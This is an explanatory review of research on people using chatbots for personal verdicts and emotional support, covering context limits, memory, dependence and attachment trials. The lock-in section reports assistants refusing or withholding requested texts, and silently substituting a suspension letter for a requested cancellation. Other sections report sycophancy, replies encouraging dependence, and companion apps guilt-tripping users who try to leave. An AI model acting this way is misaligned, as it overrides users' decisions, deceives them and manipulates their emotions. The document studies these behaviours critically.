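Someone who asks only once has the opposite problem, because they can't see that the answer could have been different. At T = 1, the person in the example has a 55% chance of being told to wait and a 12% chance of being told to quit, and either reply will be fluent and definite.

Showing the percentages would help less than it seems, because they measure how often the model produces a reply, not how likely the reply is to be good advice. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the share of "wait" from 55% to 71%, although the model has no more information about the job.

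Whether to quit a job is also one of the opening examples in a study of people who treat chatbots as oracles, asking them for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional oracles were useful partly because their answers were vague. People benefited from putting the question into words and from noticing how they reacted to the answer, as when someone tosses a coin, feels disappointed and realizes they were hoping for the other side.

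Chatbots leave people less to work out for themselves, because they give specific, confident answers and rarely ask for missing details. But someone who asks a chatbot five times, until it tells them to quit, can still learn what they want if they notice why they kept asking.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues distinguished requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in reaching one, such as a question about what might make that kind of criticism fair. An AI classifier sorted about 68,000 messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human annotators. More than 90% of the personal questions about beliefs, such as what someone meant or whether something was fair, were requests for a verdict, compared with about 45% of questions about what to do.

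The researchers also persuaded 52 regular users in the US to run the classifier on their own chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. For a given user, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict, a decision or ready-made words rose by about 40% a year. Total messages roughly doubled each year. These requests did not rise significantly as a share of all messages, though, partly because people asked less often for help writing personal messages. The older of the two public collections showed no overall increase either.

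Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Decision-making came third in their self-reports but first in their use. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, and one wondered, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount.

People may ask an AI for verdicts partly because of what they expect of a machine. In an experiment with 520 people, each participant discussed a personal decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. All the partners were language models. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The models playing humans had different instructions and may have behaved differently, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Among people who knew they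 were talking to an AI, those who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask it for a verdict.

The chatbot's behaviour seems to matter too, though less. Cheng, Lam and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a sycophantic, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Perhaps people make more of these requests when a chatbot firmly agrees or disagrees with them. The researchers counted the requests but did not measure whether people followed the answers.

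### Does admitting uncertainty reduce reliance?

One remedy is for the model to word uncertain answers less firmly. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less willing to accept or act on them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that people also became more accurate, while *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports no improvement in accuracy.

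Accuracy matters here because the aim is for people to reject bad answers and keep accepting good ones. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment appeared regardless of whether the answer was correct, so they did little to help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* likewise concludes that expressions of uncertainty should help people rely on answers selectively, rather than just raise or lower their trust. That is hard because a real product can only estimate how likely each of its answers is to be wrong.

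Hedges may also make a product less pleasant to use. *Why Bother Me Again?* reports that people who got advice from GPT in a word game were more satisfied when the advice was plain than when it had added hedges or expressions of certainty.

An AI's wording may matter less when people can check its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Someone asking whether to quit a job has no such record, and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. The wording could therefore matter more in personal decisions than in these experiments, most of which used questions with right answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that real conversations mix many cues. Citations, for example,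 can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

Another approach is to show people several answers. The evidence for it here comes mostly from people's own accounts of what influences them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who thought aloud while working on questions said that how much they relied on ChatGPT depended partly on whether its answers changed. Some became more confident after seeing the same answer several times. That is risky because a low temperature makes a model repeat its answer whether or not it is right, so five identical replies from one model are much weaker evidence than the same advice from five independent people.

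A person's willingness to remain undecided may be just as fragile. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated their willingness to decline. In some versions, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and AI advice still made them less likely to decline. If this carries over to personal choices, people with access to a chatbot may find it hard to keep saying "I don't know yet", even when that is the best available answer to whether to quit.

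For such questions, a reply can set out the considerations and leave the verdict to the person. Cheng, Lam and colleagues got models to do this more often by telling them that the user wanted to work it out alone. When three commercial models had to infer the user's goal, they assumed 47% to 58% of the time that the person wanted a fast answer. Additional training also made four smaller models less likely to give verdicts and more likely to ask clarifying questions.

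The changes that reduced verdicts most also lowered the replies' scores from a reward model. The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of replies. People choosing the reply they preferred picked the less definite one 46% of the time. Those choosing the reply that would better help them develop their own interpretation picked the less definite one 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

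## Context limits, memory and long conversations

Someone who asks about quitting in a new chat gets a new, randomly sampled answer each time. If they stay in the same chat for weeks, a different problem arises because the text the model works from grows with every message, and once it outgrows the context window, the software has to leave some of it out.

### What happens when the window is full

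Suppose a chatbot has a context window of 1,000 tokens, the developer's instructions take up 200 of them, and every message is 100 tokens long. That leaves room for eight messages, including the reply the model is about to write. In message 1, the person says they want to quit but have only two months of savings. When space runs out, the software drops the oldest messages first.

| Reply | Messages in the window | Can the model see the savings? |
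|---|---|---|
| Fourth (message 8) | 1 to 8 | Yes |
| Fifth (message 10) | 3 to 10 | No |
| Sixth (message 12) | 5 to 12 | No |

The model loses the savings figure after only four complete exchanges. If the chatbot repeated the figure in message 4, the model could still use it for the fifth reply, but not for the sixth. The remaining messages may also be misleading. If they are complaints about a manager and sympathetic answers, the model continues from the encouragement without the savings figure that counted against it. The person can still scroll up and read message 1, so they have little reason to suspect that the model can't.

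Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, describes this kind of dropping as "first in, first out". For long conversations, it recommends summarizing the earlier text instead. In the example, the software could replace messages 1 to 4 with a 100-token summary. "Unhappy at work, considering resigning, two months' savings" would keep the important facts. But "The user has decided to resign" would be wrong, because the user is only considering it, and later replies and summaries would build on the mistake.

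Another option is retrieval, in which the software keeps old messages outside the context window and searches them for text related to the latest request. If the person asks for help with a resignation letter, the search may find their complaints about their manager but miss what they said about their savings, because the request doesn't mention money.

Products combine these methods. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude summarizes earlier messages as a chat nears the limit if the user has turned on code execution, and it can still refer back to the full history. Claude's "projects" use retrieval. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, ChatGPT usually drops the earliest messages without notice, but sometimes ends the chat with a warning that it has reached its maximum length. AI Toolbox has a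 commercial interest in the problem because it sells a ChatGPT add-on that shows how full the window is.

### How much fits in late 2026

Real windows are far larger than 1,000 tokens, but their size depends heavily on what someone pays.

| Product and plan | Window in tokens |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, quick replies | 27,000 |
| ChatGPT Go and Plus, quick replies | 54,000 |
| ChatGPT Go and Plus, reasoning models | 256,000 |
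| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning models | 400,000 |
| Gemini app without a paid plan | 32,000 |
| Gemini app, AI Plus | 128,000 |
| Gemini app, AI Pro and Ultra | 1 million |
| Claude, paid plans | 200,000 to 1 million, depending on the model |

The ChatGPT figures come from AI Toolbox, which copied them from OpenAI's plan table in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Pricing* also gives 27,000 for the free plan. The Gemini figures come from Google. Software developers who connect to a model directly get a larger context window than most chat users. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, far more than any ChatGPT plan offers.

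At 100 tokens a message, 27,000 tokens hold at most 270 messages. Someone who exchanged 40 messages an evening in one chat would fill that in about a week, and would fill a million tokens in about eight months. In practice both limits come sooner, because OpenAI's instructions, the user's stored memories and the model's own reasoning also take up space. The early disclosures of people who can't pay therefore drop out of the context soonest, and some of these people turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy.

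Even when a fact fits in a large context window, it may have no effect on the model's reply. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the text gets longer, a problem it calls "context rot". Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reports complaints from users whose chats seemed to lose track well before the advertised million tokens. The complaints alone don't show whether the cause is context rot or a smaller window than Google advertises.

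### Forgotten facts and changed companions

If a chatbot forgets a fact and the person notices, they can repeat it. The mistake is harder to fix when they don't notice, such as when advice no longer takes their two months of savings into account. Forgetting can also hurt. If a chatbot spends an hour consoling someone about burnout and then suggests volunteering for extra projects, the person may conclude that it never understood them, or stop trusting what it said earlier. It is unclear how often people react in these ways, because most research on loss concerns model updates, where the loss has a different cause.

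A context limit removes text but doesn't change the model. An update replaces or retrains the model, so the manner of its replies can change even with the same chat history and stored notes. Restating a fact doesn't undo that change. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper, describes people who tried to preserve a ChatGPT companion after updates by writing instructions for how it should behave or moving it to another company's platform.

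Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

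The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some of the increase was presumably ordinary annoyance at a worse product, but posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also rose. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted words and did not assess anyone clinically. De Freitas also expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

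Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o, even though they had advance notice and OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes thousands of posts and petitions within hours of the removal. People can also grieve a companion they know is software. A Reddit user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) wrote "I know she was just lines of code" but insisted that the emotions were real.

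De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, and he doesn't think it is a problem in itself. He worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. Attachment also makes a bad model harder to correct. Some of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed was probably the same agreeableness that had distorted its advice, so an update that improves someone's decisions may feel like losing a friend.

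### How earlier replies shape later ones

Old messages affect the model's next reply while they remain in the context window, and about half of them are the model's own. Because a model continues text in keeping with what came before, three replies that promise "I'm always here for you" make a fourth such promise more likely, even if the person has just said they no longer need their friends.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When support becomes dependence*, tried to isolate this effect. They wrote 12 sequences of four user messages. Each sequence began with an ordinary request for support or advice and ended with the user rejecting other people's help or handing a decision over to the AI. In August 2026, they ran every sequence in ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, with stored memory switched off where possible.

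In one version, the chat ran normally. In the other, the researchers opened a new chat at every turn and pasted in everything the user had said so far, but not the AI's replies. Both versions therefore contained the same information about the user. Two raters scored all 288 replies.

At the first turn, one of the 36 replies in each version explicitly encouraged dependence, for example by presenting the AI as uniquely understanding. By the fourth turn, 13 of 36 did so in the normal chats and 7 of 36 in the versions without the AI's replies. Fewer replies in the normal chats clearly left the decision with the user (15 against 21) or clearly pointed them towards other people (14 against 20). The difference in encouraging dependence came mostly from the emotional sequences, where 20 of 72 replies across all four turns did so in the normal chats, against 10 of 72 without the AI's replies. In the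 sequences about decisions, the counts were 6 and 4.

These numbers are small, and after a correction for testing three outcomes, the gap widened significantly only for pointing users towards other people. The user's messages became more extreme as the AI's replies accumulated, so the design can't show which of the two widened the gap. Each prompt produced only one reply, so the random variation described earlier could have affected the results. A single message containing four increasingly desperate statements may also make the pattern easier to spot than the same statements spread over a chat.

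Shin and colleagues' comparison of one long message with several short ones found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The drift is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain, and results from four turns are weak evidence about conversations of four hundred turns.

Wei and colleagues deliberately left out emergencies such as imminent self-harm, so their results don't show whether crisis safeguards weaken in long chats. Anthropic's warning about recall gives some reason for concern, because a model can hardly act on a remark about hopelessness from 300 messages ago if the remark no longer affects its replies.

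### When the old picture of a user wins

Stored memory carries information from one chat into the next, even after it has gone out of date. Suppose a chatbot saved the note "wants to leave their job" during a user's bad week, and the user has since made peace with their manager. A month later, the user asks whether they can afford a mortgage and gets a gloomy answer, based on the old note, that treats them as about to lose their income. They may never find out that the note affected the answer.

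User ratings may not reveal such effects. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful users found the AI, whereas stock advice tailored to people's circumstances changed their choices.

Research by Jain and colleagues suggests that memory can increase sycophancy. *When History Overrides Intent*, published in October 2026, examines nearly the opposite failure, which it calls relational schema lock-in. The model gives more weight to its conclusions about the user from earlier exchanges than to what the user says now, and overrides a new instruction without permission.

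The paper collects 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had already tried that day and accused the user of procrastinating. In another, the assistant declined a technical request and cited the user's earlier, unrelated remark about sleeping badly. People who post such stories are not a representative sample, so the paper also reports direct tests of six models.

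In the main test, each model spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether removing a senior employee called Alex had been right. The executive then changed their mind and asked for an email or announcement putting the new decision into effect. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Claude usually held the text back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, but rarely refused outright. The five models given the same requests without the earlier discussion wrote all 130 texts, so the discussion caused the resistance.

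Models that complied sometimes changed the content. DeepSeek altered 29 of its 44 texts, mostly by adding unrequested apologies or self-blame. In another test, a founder talked through taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote an email announcing that decision in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld the email in 45 and announced a pause or delay instead in 36.

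To test how this affects people, the researcher had 360 participants in the US manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They used an AI assistant to write a letter recommending the startup to other investors. After the lead investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted and differed between groups.

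When the assistant wrote the letter as asked, 88.3% of participants sent a cancellation. When it openly questioned the decision first, between 46.8% and 59.6% sent a letter, and every letter was a cancellation. When it silently wrote a letter suspending the investment instead of cancelling it, 86.7% sent a letter, but only 11.7% sent a cancellation and the other 75% sent the assistant's version. Participants in this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than did those whose assistant wrote the letter as asked.

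Some of the 45 participants who sent the substituted letter may have been content with a suspension, since 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend in the end, although 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Even with an obedient assistant, 43.3% ended up preferring suspension, so many participants can't have been very firmly set on cancelling. They had no real money at stake, and they could approve the letter, ask for changes or hold it back, but not edit it themselves. The history also came from a single long interaction, and it remains untested whether stored memory has the same effect across separate chats.

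A chatbot should sometimes bring up the past. If the person in the example has spent a week deciding to stay in their job and then demands a resignation letter late on a Sunday night, the earlier decision may be the one they endorse on reflection, and a reminder could help them act on it. One programmer in the public reports told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and they were delighted.

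People should be able to see an assistant's objection and overrule it. Claude's habit of withholding the text is irritating, and open resistance stopped many people in the experiment from acting, but they knew that the assistant was arguing with them. An assistant that alters the letter takes the decision away without any argument. Asking permission first is more respectful, but it also affects what people do. When the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view, 60.7% sent the letter, about the same share as when it bluntly resisted.

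### Does continuity turn support into dependence?

Wei and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI that is always available and already has the background is easier to turn to than a friend who needs the whole story. Each conversation gives the AI more background that the friend lacks, so the next conversation is easier still. Even if none of the AI's replies is bad on its own, the person may eventually bring every worry and decision to it and get little practice at handling them alone or with other people.

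People also want these features in a good doctor or therapist. A patient who sees the same clinician for years doesn't have to keep retelling painful events, and the clinician may notice a decline that no single appointment would reveal. Wei and colleagues accept that continuity could make an AI safer in this way. A chatbot can't tell from one message whether a user is in the wrong job or just having a bad week, but it can point out the pattern if it remembers five miserable Sundays.

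Their own data suggest that the benefit isn't automatic. Even when the models saw only the user's words, in an order that showed growing dependence, replies that explicitly encouraged dependence rose from 1 in 36 to 7 in 36. But the researchers didn't test models that saw only the latest message, so the history may still have helped. The study also had no human participants, so its link between encouraging replies and dependent users is conjecture.

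The comparison with human care also leaves out the limits on that care. Appointments end, clinicians answer to colleagues and professional rules, and a good therapist hopes the patient will eventually stop coming. A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to want its users to leave. Continuity in care is therefore a better argument for an AI that remembers the facts than for one that promises to always be there.

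Software could carry forward what a user has disclosed while trimming the AI's own reassurances. The experiment tested a similar change by removing the AI's earlier replies, which kept every fact the user had disclosed and produced somewhat better answers. Some users would probably find the result colder, and after the reactions to Replika and GPT-5, a company would have to expect them to miss the old version.

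## Emotional support: attachment and reliance

Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, according to a study that Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports a similar figure for the UK. Of 2,028 adults chosen to match the census, 33% had sought company, conversation or emotional support from AI in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% did so daily. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gawel's leaves out people who never use AI and the British one includes chatting for company. Most of the British users had used general-purpose chatbots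 such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used companion apps.

The Reddit users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* liked being able to talk to a chatbot anonymously. Some used it to rehearse difficult conversations or think through their religious beliefs. In a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). But a survey of current users can't show how lonely they would have been without the app, and people it didn't help had probably stopped using it.

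### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 people to find out how relationship-seeking AI affects its users. Relationship-seeking behaviour invites a bond, for example by joking, claiming feelings or past experiences, or showing a personal interest in the user. The researchers wanted to vary the strength of this behaviour in small steps, as a drug trial varies a dose.

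They did this with a steering vector. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took thousands of prompts, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. From these pairs they trained another list of numbers, the steering vector, which pushes the model towards the relationship-seeking kind of reply when software adds it to the activations:

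new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the model's activations. In a made-up example, if an activation is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, the activation becomes 1.0 at λ = 0.5 and 0.4 at λ = −1. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. Negative values make it cold and formal. The strength of a written instruction to be friendly is harder to control precisely, and a participant's messages can get the model to stop following it.

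In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the steered model. Its relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and its coherence didn't change significantly.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses between −1 and 1. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The trial also randomized whether they discussed their emotional and personal lives or debated UK policy, and whether the AI had a memory of earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

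### Fading appeal and rising sadness

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI (λ below 0), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen slightly with each session for relationship-seeking AI and risen slightly for relationship-avoiding AI. People never found relationship-seeking AI significantly more helpful.

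Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of attachment that the researchers call separation distress. Over the month, their ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster at higher doses. Novelty wears off in human friendships too, but people usually feel better understood as time passes.

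Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 were. Newer models scored higher, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. If that is right, a company that made such a model somewhat warmer to improve its ratings would also move it towards the dose that produces the most attachment. Later models may differ, and at least one company has already moved the other way with GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor.

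The level of warmth that people like most also produces the most attachment, so developers get no warning of attachment from ratings. Single-session ratings, which developers usually train on, exaggerate how much people will like a warm model later. Waiting a month to collect ratings would only partly help, because people still rated the warm versions slightly higher by then.

### Personal topics and memory

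The topic of conversation and the AI's manner had different effects. The first column of figures in the table below compares positive doses with negative ones and leaves out the unsteered model, so its differences are larger than a company should expect from adding the same warmth to an ordinary chatbot.

| Measure, 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional minus political topics |
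|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The AI's manner mostly affected how close people felt to it, while the topic mostly affected how much they relied on it. Reliance was 8.61 points higher for emotional topics than for political ones (95% confidence interval 6.35 to 10.87). This difference grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, even though people found the emotional conversations less helpful. A company could therefore make its chatbot more businesslike and still see people come to rely on it for their personal problems.

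Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They combined two questions, one about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice that week. Someone who has spent the week discussing insomnia has much more advice to try than someone who has spent it debating policy. But this would explain a constant gap better than a growing one, unless the advice took time to put into practice.

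Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some measures of people's relationship with the AI but had no detectable effect on most. In that part of the trial, the software gave the model summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. People noticed, scoring the AI 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33.0 without memory. But memory moved people only about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and didn't affect their emotional or social health.

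One explanation is that people can mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still scored 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that memory alone makes people attached, although a month of short daily chats is a weak test of how people might respond to an AI that remembers years of what they have confided.

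At the end, participants could finish immediately or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the AI. After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% of those who'd had only one session. The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, but those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9).

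### What the month did for wellbeing and autonomy

After a conversation, relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood 2.9 points more than the cold versions did, but this advantage shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The estimate for emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06), which rules out a large average benefit.

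People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who'd had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful rather than caused direct harm. The participants were ordinary adults paid to talk on schedule, and someone who opens a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake might benefit more.

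All of these results concern wellbeing, which doesn't determine whether a person runs their own life or is under someone else's influence. The increased intention to seek AI companionship is more relevant to autonomy, because it suggests that exposure to one AI changed what people wanted from AI in general. There was no such effect a month after a single session.

Wanting more of something after trying it is normal, and good friends have the same effect. The new wish would threaten autonomy if people wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Kirk and colleagues measured the wish but not whether people were glad to have it. Over the month, 23.4% of participants liked the AI less and less while their separation distress rose, and many of them plausibly would rather not have felt that way. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 12 who discussed emotional topics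 with a relationship-seeking AI instead of policy with a relationship-avoiding one. But they based each person's trend in distress on only four weekly answers, the last given just before access ended.

The AI's manner also affected whether people believed it was conscious. Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and were 4.9 points more inclined to think it really was conscious. The steering vector had only changed how the model talked, so people had gained no good evidence for the new belief. Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer may keep talking to it out of pity, which is a poor basis for deciding how to spend their time.

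### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an earlier trial with ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4o. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

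On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The differences between groups were tiny. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people assigned to personal topics scored about 0.06 points lower than people who could choose their topics. On a four-point scale of loneliness, they scored about 0.03 points higher. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, the opposite of what one might expect if a humanlike voice created attachment.

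Although participants were randomized, these comparisons are also less reliable because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. Voice users chose to talk for longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparisons at equal time therefore match fairly keen text users with less keen voice users, who may differ in other ways. The 39% of the 2,539 recruits who finished the study may also not be typical of the rest.

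The result for personal topics may not contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding of more reliance after emotional conversations, because the two trials measured different things. Fang and colleagues' scale measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included taking its advice. Someone could take a chatbot's advice more often without feeling a greater need for it. When Kirk and colleagues asked about separation distress, the topic made no significant difference. The comparison groups also differed, since people free to talk about anything could discuss their personal lives too.

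People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to a chatbot. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

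### What people do on ChatGPT outside a trial

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied the public's everyday use of ChatGPT. Software classified more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without any person reading them. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

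Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed any given cue rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use mostly stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. People chose whether to answer, so the responses may not represent all users.

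Patterns in everyday use can be misleading about causes. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to type or speak, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people outside the trial choose voice when they already want an emotional conversation.

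The data on everyday use are from late 2024, and OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers. Still, because emotional use is concentrated in a small group, a company that monitors only average wellbeing could miss serious dependence. If one user in a hundred becomes seriously dependent, the average across all users will hardly change.

### Appeals when users try to leave

In all these studies, people became attached to the AI or came to rely on it through ordinary conversation. Some companion apps apply pressure more directly, when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) calls this a conversational "dark pattern", a term for design that steers users against their own interests.

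The researchers tested six apps by having GPT play a human user. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected the next reply, gathering 200 per app. In a 2026 webinar on the research, De Freitas said that over a third of the replies were manipulative. People often say goodbye before they close such an app, so the tactic has many chances to work.

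The researchers sorted the replies into six categories. Some companions hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded to know where the user was going, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. In the most extreme category, the companion suggested that the user couldn't leave without its permission, in one case by describing itself grabbing the user's arm.

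De Freitas and colleagues also ran four experiments with human participants. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), all six tactics made people stay longer and send more messages than a reply without manipulation did. Some participants felt angry, guilty or "creeped out". Five of the six companies used such tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

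This is the clearest evidence in emotional support of an effect on autonomy. The person has already decided to leave, and the reply exploits their reluctance to hurt someone or walk off in the middle of a conversation, without giving them a new reason to stay. The harm to wellbeing from a few extra messages may be trivial, and some of those messages were presumably people explaining that they were leaving. A friend who says "Already?" does something similar, but the friend really will miss the person's company. An AI companion that says "I need you!" misleads anyone who takes it literally.

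Nor do the experiments show that such appeals create lasting attachment. The anger they provoked might even drive some users away.

### Is it attachment or addiction?

In a review that Dolan reported in December 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues conclude that 12 studies of social robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 fall short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, feel secure enough because of it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. Addiction requires a loss of control, use that crowds out other parts of life, or persistence despite real harm.

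The review's 12 studies are not an exhaustive set, because the researchers had lost the detailed records of their first search and had to reconstruct the selection. Also, a study that didn't examine whether a chatbot helped people explore the world couldn't have found that it did. The review therefore shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that these bonds aren't attachment.

Still, the criticism applies to much of the research described here. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, and their question about wanting to discuss problems between sessions comes close to measuring whether people turn to the chatbot when distressed. None of their weekly questions covered feeling secure enough to explore. The average scores for separation distress, reliance and feeling understood were all below 50, the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. "Attachment" in that trial therefore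 means a small average shift on several questions, not strong longing for a chatbot among all 2,000 participants.

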